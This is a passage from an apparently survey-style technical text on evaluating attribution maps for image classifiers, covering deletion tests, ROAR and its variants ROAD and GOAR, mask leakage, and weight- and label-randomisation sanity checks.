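Distribution shift can affect a map before any pixels are deleted. Samek and colleagues tested the plain gradient on a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scene photos. On new photos from MIT Places, the gradient at first clearly beat a random order, but on photos from another collection, SUN397, it did worse than random. They suggest that the network's gradients are unreliable for photos unlike its training photos.

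In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) test explanations without deleting pixels. They arrange four ImageNet photos in a square, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and check which photos receive the credit. Their precision score is the share of positive credit that falls on the two correct photos, so chance is 0.5. They used 10,000 of these mosaics with a ResNet-50 and a VGG11, an older and shallower network.

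LIME had the highest average precision on the ResNet-50 but the fifth highest on the VGG11, where Grad-CAM led. After also counting negative scores, which should fall on the other two photos, Fresz and colleagues recommend layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP (Kernel SHAP with 64 square patches) for ImageNet. Integrated gradients scored close to 0.5 on most measures. Fresz and colleagues did not test the plain gradient or DeepLIFT.

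The mosaics have no filled-in pixels, but they are still unusual pictures, and the ResNet-50's top prediction was the class in question for only 63% of them. The test also assumes that all the evidence for a class lies in the photos of that class. In addition, a map that marked only a single pixel in one photo of the class would get perfect scores.

### Fine-grained and coarse maps

The plain gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP score each pixel separately, and neighbouring pixels often get very different scores. Grad-CAM, RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP with superpixels score whole regions. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT did well on some tests and Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP on others.

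Deleting the top pixels of a fine-grained map scatters small holes over the photo. These can disrupt the network's filters across a large area, so the probability falls quickly. Deleting the top pixels of a coarse map removes one region, and the network may still recognise the object from the rest. Insertion favours coarse maps instead, because they may restore a whole head or wheel early on. A few thousand scattered pixels from a fine-grained map don't form a recognisable object.

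The scores fit this account. In the survey, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the two best deletion scores and the two worst insertion scores, while RISE and XRAI had the best insertion scores. In *M4*, integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but worse when the least relevant were removed first.

Deep SHAP clearly beat Grad-CAM on superpixel removal in Gevaert and colleagues' example, although the test might be expected to favour coarse maps. This may be because the test averages the scores within each superpixel, which removes much of the speckle from a fine-grained map like Deep SHAP's. Grad-CAM's grid may also be too coarse for this test, since each of its 49 cells covers 1,024 pixels of the photo, about twice the size of an average superpixel.

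The mosaic test averages over even larger areas, yet integrated gradients did poorly on it. Fresz and colleagues observe that the method's positive and negative scores are nearly balanced and look mostly like noise, so they roughly cancel out within each photo.

However, detail alone doesn't determine the result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, ran deletion and insertion on 2,000 ImageNet photos with a VGG16, setting deleted pixels to zero. Their own method scores individual pixels, but it had the best results overall, ahead of Grad-CAM. It also led on Sensitivity-*n*, tested on 1,000 photos, when they removed more than about 100 pixels. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP had relatively low correlations on that test. The new method uses a deeper layer of the network to help score the pixels,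 which may make its maps less noisy than those of other fine-grained methods. Smoothing every map to the same resolution before ranking the pixels would help separate the effect of detail from the quality of the explanation.

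## Retraining the classifier after removing pixels

To reduce the effect of distribution shift on deletion tests, Hooker and colleagues train a new network on photos that already have holes in them. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a network and use it to compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels of each image with the dataset's average colour.
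3. Train a new network with the same architecture, from scratch, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

A lower accuracy is better, because it means the map found the pixels that a network needs to tell the classes apart.

### The toy dataset

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with a known answer. Each example has 16 features:

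*x* = *az*/10 + *d*η + ε/10

The label depends on whether the random number *z* is positive. Only the first four entries of *a* are nonzero, so only four features contain *z*. The random number η adds noise to all the features at once, in proportions set by *d*, and ε adds a little more.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests the effect of retraining on a least-squares model with 16 features, 12 of them uninformative. It removes the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good even though it was the worst possible. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

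This argument for retraining is weaker than it looks, because the original model relies on the 12 "uninformative" features. The shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, and the model uses these features to estimate the noise and subtract it, so removing them makes its predictions worse. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features contain the label information, but a faithful map of the original model would also assign some importance to the other 12.

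### Results on ImageNet

The full experiment used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (photos of food) and Birdsnap (photos of birds). Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods, counting variants, and made 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total.

Removing pixels at random did surprisingly little damage when the network was retrained. With 90% of the pixels gone, a retrained network still labelled 63.53% of the ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 76.68% when no pixels were removed. Without retraining, accuracy was only 0.5%, so retraining recovered about 83% of the lost accuracy. Distribution shift may not explain all of that recovery, because a retrained network can also learn to use evidence that the first network ignored.

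The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies in per cent. The last column comes from the reverse test, Keep And Retrain, where higher accuracy is better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad use the plain gradient in this table.

| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
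| Plain gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 | 53.38 |

Plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal on all three datasets, apart from small leads for Guided Backpropagation when 10% of pixels were removed. With 90% of the ImageNet pixels removed, they also did worse than the edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad made the plain gradient worse. On Food-101, with 90% of pixels removed, the retrained classifier still reached 83.14% accuracy with SmoothGrad, compared with 78.36% for the gradient alone and 84.54% for clean photos.

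SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else, whichever of the three basic methods they were applied to. Hooker and colleagues observed that both seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the photo. They left the reason for future work.

### What squaring reveals about signed scores

SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad only in squaring, so Hooker and colleagues also tested squaring without averaging. All three basic methods then did slightly better than random removal, and with 90% of pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation's result improved by 8.43%. But squaring alone explains only a small part of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead.

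Squaring changes the ranking in the same way as taking absolute values, moving pixels with strongly negative attributions from the bottom to the top. This makes sense for the plain gradient because a negative derivative means that darkening the pixel would raise the score, and the network may be just as sensitive to that pixel as to one with a positive derivative. The original saliency maps use absolute values. ROAR's worst result for the gradient therefore applies to a signed version that many people don't use.

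In integrated gradients, a negative score marks a pixel as evidence against the class. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, explain how such pixels can still help a retrained network. Suppose a patch of fur raises the logit for "wolf" by 2 and the logit for "husky" by 4. If husky is the main competing class, the fur lowers the probability of "wolf" and gets a negative score, even though it rules out boats, teapots and most other classes. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the fur stays in the photo and the new network can learn from it.

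The last two columns of the table fit this account. Removing the top 90% of pixels by integrated gradients leaves the lowest-scoring 10%, and a network trained on those pixels reaches 68.20% accuracy. A network trained on the highest-scoring 10% reaches 70.38%. Both are more accurate than a network trained on a random 10%, so the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pixels both seem to carry information about the class.

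Cai and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to rank pixels by absolute value. With integrated gradients and 90% of the features removed, this made accuracy 6% lower than random removal did. The other is to keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed this keeping test because it separated the methods poorly, but its results also differ greatly from those of the removal test. With only the top 10% of the ImageNet pixels kept, integrated gradients clearly beats random selection, while the plain-gradient versions of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad don't. On Food-101 and Birdsnap, those two beat random selection at that level but still trail integrated gradients.

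### Smaller tests with DeepLIFT and SHAP

Hooker and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, LIME or SHAP. The amount of computation is a likely obstacle for LIME. At its default of 1,000 runs per photo, it would need about 1.3 billion runs on ImageNet before any retraining began.

Other researchers have run ROAR on smaller datasets, mostly CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) used CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, with three networks trained for each method and removal level. Plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients again did poorly, and Grad-CAM did much better.

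Zhang and colleagues included Deep SHAP in a test on CIFAR-10. Accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, as with integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM again did well.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Both did worse than random, as did plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. On MNIST, the methods were almost impossible to tell apart.

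Fine-grained methods therefore did poorly in more than one laboratory and on more than one dataset. None of these tests included LIME or Kernel SHAP on images.

### The retrained network is not the one explained

Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift. But it does so by replacing the network that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features than a test of a particular model.

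Hooker and colleagues reply that a drop in accuracy is still meaningful, especially if it is larger than under random removal, because the removed pixels were then very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or the remaining pixels contain the same information. They test several removal levels because accuracy should drop sharply once they remove the last copy of the information.

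This reply defends a good score better than a bad one. A faithful map can score badly because the remaining pixels still hold plenty of evidence, as with the 7 that a network can recognise from either stroke. A sharp drop in accuracy at 90% removal also doesn't show which of the earlier removals mattered. Hooker and colleagues exclude models that ignore some of their inputs, such as simple decision rules, unless the tester recomputes the map after each retraining, a step they consider unnecessary for deep networks.

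Cai and colleagues keep the original network's hidden layers fixed and retrain only the final classification layer, on images that retain the top-ranked pixels. Using 10% of the training data and 10% of the training epochs makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. The new final layer can adapt to the missing pixels, but only by using the features that the original network computes.

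Vision transformers may not need retraining. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photos and found that a ResNet-50 often predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Training the ResNet on photos with half the patches missing made its predictions much more stable. With a vision transformer, the tester can leave patches out instead of painting over them. Training with missing patches hardly changed the transformer's behaviour.

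Jain and colleagues then removed LIME's top patches from the photos. On the ResNet, this changed the predictions no faster than removing random patches. On the transformer, removing the patches picked out by LIME's maps for that network changed the predictions fastest, ahead of using maps for an identical architecture trained from a different random start. This is good evidence that LIME's maps can reflect a particular network. It also suggests that the ResNet result was partly due to the test.

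### How the shape of the holes gives away the class

Unlike ordinary deletion, retraining shows the new network thousands of altered photos, so the network can learn to recognise a class from the shape of the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem using mutual information, I(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*, in bits.

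Let *C* be the class, *x*′ the altered image and *M* the mask, which records which pixels the tester removed. We can count the information that *x*′ and *M* together carry about the class in two ways, starting with either one:

I(*C*; *M*) + I(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) = I(*C*; *x*′) + I(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The vertical bar means "when we already know". Rearranging gives the decomposition:

I(*C*; *x*′) = I(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + I(*C*; *M*) − I(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

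The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If every hole has the same flat colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

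Rong and colleagues give the example of a task where the class is whether an object is on the left or right of the picture. A good map marks the object, and the tester paints over it. The remaining pixels don't indicate the class, but the hole is on the left for one class and on the right for the other. If the classes are equally common, the mask carries one bit of information about the class. The new network can then classify every image correctly, so the map gets the worst possible score even though it marked exactly the right pixels.

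A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from smoothed integrated gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on full photos. A second small network could identify the filled-in pixels almost perfectly, so filling them in hid very little of the mask's information.

Mask leakage may explain why so many methods did worse than random removal. A random mask contains no information about the class, while a mask from any reasonable map does, if only because it follows the outline of the object. Random removal therefore has an advantage over every method compared with it. Rong and colleagues did not measure mask leakage on ImageNet, so how much it contributed to the original results is unknown.

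### ROAD: hiding the holes

ROAD (RemOve And Debias) replaces removed pixels with colours that are harder to spot. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averaging.

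The filled photos also look more natural, which reduces distribution shift, so ROAD skips the retraining. On CIFAR-10, evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

Rong and colleagues compared eight methods, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. The table gives the rank correlations between the resulting rankings of the methods.

| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10 | Flat fill | ROAD's fill |
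|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The new fill also changed how the methods ranked. Among four versions of integrated gradients tested with retraining, the SmoothGrad version moved from last to first when the most important pixels were removed first. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, ranked in the last two places. But even with the flat fill, they had ranked below ordinary integrated gradients, so the change of dataset matters too.

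The evidence is weaker for larger photos. On Food-101, rankings with and without retraining still agreed well under ROAD's fill, with a correlation of 0.81. But without retraining, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.03, lower than the 0.32 for a flat fill. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. Agreement between removal orders also shows only consistency, since two tests can agree because they share a bias.

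### Blurring a map improves its score

Suppose someone blurs every attribution map before the test. The blur uses only the map, without looking at the network, so it can't add information about how the network works. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, build an objection to ROAR on this fact. In their notation, *Z* stands for the network and the attribution method, *X* for the image, *A* for the map and *Ã* for the processed map. The data processing inequality then states:

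I(*Z*; *Ã* | *X*) ≤ I(*Z*; *A* | *X*)

If the processed map still scores better, a better ROAR score alone is not evidence that a map contains more information about the network.

The proof that this can happen uses images of two independent pixels, each 0 or 1, where the label equals the first pixel. One version of *Z* gives the map (2, 1) and the other gives (1, 2). The tester removes the pixel with the higher score. With the second map, the first pixel stays in place, so a network retrained on those images can be right every time.

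We can replace both maps with their total, minus a tiny amount for the second pixel. Both become (3, slightly less than 3), so the map no longer contains any information about *Z*. But the tester now always removes the first pixel, and the retrained network does no better than chance, so the uninformative map gets a better score than the original maps.

The processing rule does well here by chance, because it favours the first pixel and the label happens to be there. Song and colleagues therefore tested simple filters on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photos of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photos of birds). They used nine kinds of map, including controls, at three removal levels on each dataset, for a total of 81 comparisons. A slight Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby improved the ROAR score in 74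 and the ROAD score in 76. Many of the gains were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

Blurring can make a map better without adding information, just as averaging noisy measurements can give a better estimate. A higher score after blurring is therefore not proof that the test is wrong. The stronger evidence comes from two controls that both ignore the network. One removes random single pixels and the other removes one random rectangle. These are the retrained accuracies on CUB-200:

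| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Removing the rectangle does far more damage because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing head or wing. With 90% of pixels removed, accuracy falls to 5.33%, below the 9.23% for VarGrad with the plain gradient on Birdsnap. The datasets and training differ, so these figures can't establish whether VarGrad is better than a rectangle. But the rectangle's result shows that beating random pixels, even by 50 percentage points, is not enough evidence that a map reflects the network.

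Song and colleagues also measured each map's total variation, which is how much neighbouring scores differ. It accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods, depending on the dataset and removal level. They recommend reporting it next to the ROAR score. A random-rectangle control would also be useful.

The earlier results fit this pattern. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed the maps from their own method, its score rose to Grad-CAM's level. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that grainy maps leave parts of a feature visible, while smooth ones cover it completely. Kim and colleagues used ROAR on CIFAR-10 to support their coarse-to-fine variant of integrated gradients. With half the pixels removed, it lowered accuracy to about 30%, further than any competing method did. If its maps are also smoother, that could explain some of its lead.

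### GOAR: subtracting the map

Park and colleagues object to erasing pixels at all. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. Either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy falls only after both are erased. The maps (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) therefore get the same result once two pixels are erased, although only the first has the right proportions. ROAD has the same limitation.

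GOAR (Geometric Remove-and-Retrain) instead subtracts a growing multiple of the map from the image. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, then makes the result look natural again. After retraining, the tester counts the images the network has misclassified at any step so far.

In an artificial task with 64 features, Park and colleagues mixed the correct map with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD scores hardly changed, while GOAR scores worsened. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, GOAR separated the methods clearly, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best.

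That ranking may partly follow from the test's design. A gradient is a direction in which to change the image, so subtracting it from the image makes sense. Integrated gradients and SHAP produce contributions to a score, and subtracting a contribution from a pixel's brightness has no clear meaning. Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels, which is how most people use attribution maps.

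GOAR also depends heavily on the diffusion model. Without it, every method again scored below random, because the retrained network learned to recognise traces of the subtracted maps. Park and colleagues warn that the diffusion model may not remove smooth, large-scale traces, which could still reveal the class.

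## Changing the network, the labels or the input and watching the map

Deletion and retraining tests evaluate a map by measuring changes in a classifier's score or accuracy. Other tests compare two maps of the same image, made before and after a change. The map should change if the change erases what the network has learned, and stay much the same if it doesn't affect the network's decision.

### Random weights

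Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers. In the cascading version of their test, they started with the top layer, which produces the logits, and worked down until the whole network was random. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, one per block of layers. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They also tested a small convolutional network and a small fully connected network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

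They used rank correlation to measure how similar the maps were, once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. For photos they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of their edges. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photos with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

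The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. They also failed outside the usual benchmarks. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps whether the weights were trained or completely random.

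The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after many blocks had been randomised, and the unsigned rank correlation and both visual measures stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Randomising one layer at a time led to the same conclusions.

### Shuffled labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the network's design but shuffled the training labels, then trained the network until it got more than 95% of the training images right. It could only do this by memorising the shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how a network recognises a 3 shouldn't look the same for a network that can't recognise one. They ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so it gives no evidence about photos.

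The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could take them for a sensible explanation. Many signs flipped in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the digit stayed clearly visible.

Attribution maps could help find the small share of labels that are wrong in most real datasets. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the labels flipped. They compared its maps for the mislabelled training images with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM between the two was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried, including LIME and Kernel SHAP.

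The maps would therefore be little help in finding the wrong labels. This isn't necessarily a fault in the methods. Since 90% of the labels were still correct, the network may have relied on the same parts of the bird in both cases.

### Why the outline survives

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient at each pixel by *x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ, the difference between the pixel and the reference. Randomising the weights makes the average gradient random but doesn't affect the difference. Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially for sparse images such as MNIST digits.

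A linear classifier shows the same thing in symbols. If *F*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, the gradient is *w*ᵢ at every point on the path, so integrated gradients gives

*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ *w*ᵢ dα = (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × *w*ᵢ

With random weights, the result is a noisy copy of the image. The derivation by Adebayo and colleagues has an extra α inside the integral and gives half the correct value, which breaks completeness. For the weights (2, 5), the image (1, 0) and a black reference, the output rises by 2, but the halved scores add up to 1. The error doesn't affect their argument, because halving every score changes neither the ranking nor the picture.

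The high unsigned correlation on MNIST comes from how the maps were compared. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported that random and trained networks give visually and numerically similar maps. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed this finding for integrated gradients to discarding the signs and including the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit and always score zero with a black reference.

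Taking absolute values leaves all those zeros tied for the lowest rank in both maps. If 80% of the pixels are zero in both and the rest have unrelated random scores, the rank correlation is still about 0.98. If the signs are kept, the random scores fall above and below the zeros equally often, so the correlation disappears.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test for integrated gradients on 50 MNIST digits. The signed correlation fell to 0.0. With absolute values and no black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random and levelled off at about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated sets of random numbers have a correlation of 0.42, so the integrated gradients maps had changed about as much as the method's formula allows.

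They also drew the positive and negative scores separately. In these drawings, the trained network's maps marked whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. Adebayo and colleagues say that their longer paper, which reports the correlation both with and without the signs of the scores, addresses these concerns.

Integrated gradients depends on the learned weights, but a viewer may not notice when those weights are replaced. Sundararajan and Taly accept that this matters, because people look at the picture rather than the numbers, and they don't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

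### How random filters find edges

The plain gradient can also show outlines for an untrained network, even though it isn't multiplied by the image. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an evenly coloured area, every pixel has the same pattern of active ReLUs around it, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient.

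A single row of pixels is enough for an example. Suppose the brightness is 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and continues evenly on both sides. An arbitrary filter multiplies a pixel by −3 and each of its neighbours by 2, then adds the results:

| Pixel | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter output before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
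| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

Only the ReLU at the fourth pixel is off. The gradient is 1 wherever the brightness is uniform and changes abruptly near the step, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. Adebayo and colleagues think something similar may hold for stacked layers, but they don't prove it.

Guided Backpropagation and its variants reacted least to randomisation, and their maps were also the most similar to an edge detector's output. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photo except its edges, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

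### DeepLIFT, SHAP and LIME

DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP also multiply by the difference between the input and a reference. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared integrated gradients with and without this multiplication while randomising an Inception network from the top down. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half as high as with it. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions after the first step.

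The maps from DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP, again without the multiplication, also changed when the weights were randomized. The evidence is limited, since Kokhlikyan and colleagues worked with single images and checked some of their measures on ten, and people normally use the maps with the multiplication. Without it, integrated gradients becomes an average gradient, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution and no longer satisfies completeness. Ordinary DeepLIFT probably keeps the outline, as integrated gradients does. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing both versions to see how much of the picture comes from the input.

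*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also tries to remove the outline, by modifying gradient times input. For a network trained on random MNIST labels, the ordinary method still produces a map with a visible 3, but the modified method does not. This makes the map harder to mistake for an explanation when the network is broken, but doesn't show that the method correctly explains a working network.

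LIME and Kernel SHAP scores should change when the network's weights are randomized, because both methods rely only on the classifier's outputs, and when the outputs change, the scores generally do too. LIME's superpixels stay the same, because the software divides the image into them without using the network. Their borders often follow the object, so part of its outline can remain in the picture, as it does with integrated gradients.

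The best figures for these two methods come from a related experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in the 2020 paper. They explained the same Fashion-MNIST pictures through a network trained on Fashion-MNIST and through networks trained on something else, then compared the maps. These are averages over 190 pictures:

| Method | SSIM, MNIST network | Rank correlation, MNIST network | SSIM, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
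|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.64 | −0.002 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.010 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.41 | 0.034 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.510 | 0.80 | 0.250 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.370 | 0.87 | 0.028 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP changed the most by SSIM, and their rank correlations were close to zero. With a third network, trained on birds and dogs, LIME's maps had an SSIM of 0.72 and a rank correlation of 0.18. Both methods use randomly altered copies of the image, so some of the change would also appear between two runs on the same network, which makes the result a weak pass. VarGrad, one of the two clear winners of Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, gave the most similar-looking maps of the seven methods.

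The 2020 paper also includes a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier. They saw its predictions along with maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They firmly rejected a network whose top layer was random, but because of its wrong labels and rarely because of the maps.

### Does the result depend on the task?

The digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so even an untrained network responds to it. A correct map of that network could therefore look like a correct map of the trained one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the weight-randomisation test does not distinguish this effect from a failure of the method. The same problem may arise with ImageNet photos, which often have one centred object.

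They designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than an untrained one:

- They deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They placed two small ImageNet photos next to each other, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. Its accuracy was about 77%.

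In all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both produced maps that differed clearly from those of the random network. When the picture contained two objects, both methods marked the one that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example pictures rather than similarity scores, and it covers only these two methods. It does show that Guided Backpropagation responds to some changes in the network. But they chose the tasks so that training would change the early layers, and the 2020 tests by Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive mainly to the later ones, so the two findings can both be true. Someone debugging an ordinary photo classifier still needs a map that changes when the later layers are broken.

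### Does it depend on the similarity measure and the order?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two kinds of test that ranked explanation methods in opposite orders. In the first, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photos with blurred copies and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The weight-randomisation test reversed this order.

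Part of the explanation lies in the formula for SSIM. For two patches *A* and *B* with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + *C*₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + *C*₁)] × [(2σ_AB + *C*₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*₂)]

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the second factor is usually tiny. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, so a low similarity may reflect the noise in a method as much as its response to the weights.

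Two maps can have an SSIM of 0.70 and no rank correlation, as with the plain gradient in the table. This can happen when both maps are nearly flat apart from a few spikes, because *C*₂ then dominates the second factor of the SSIM formula and pushes it towards 1.

The results for Grad-CAM show how much the choice of measure matters. In the original Inception v3 experiment, its SSIM stayed high throughout the cascading randomization, close to that of Guided Backpropagation. Yet Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed the test and Guided Backpropagation failed it.

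Randomising a network from the top down also creates a problem, because the lower layers still work as before. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found this pattern with layer-wise relevance propagation on a VGG-16, where lakes, grass and skin stayed irrelevant after they randomised everything above the twelfth layer.

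They also prove that strongly active units tend to keep their influence. The proof compares two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other, that both connect to the next layer with random weights. If the more active group's total contribution is positive, the less active group's total has at most about a 3% chance of being larger.

In a ResNet, each block's input also bypasses the block, so randomising one layer leaves much of the signal intact. After Binder and colleagues randomised a layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits for the thousand classes were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The network had changed only in part, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent it.

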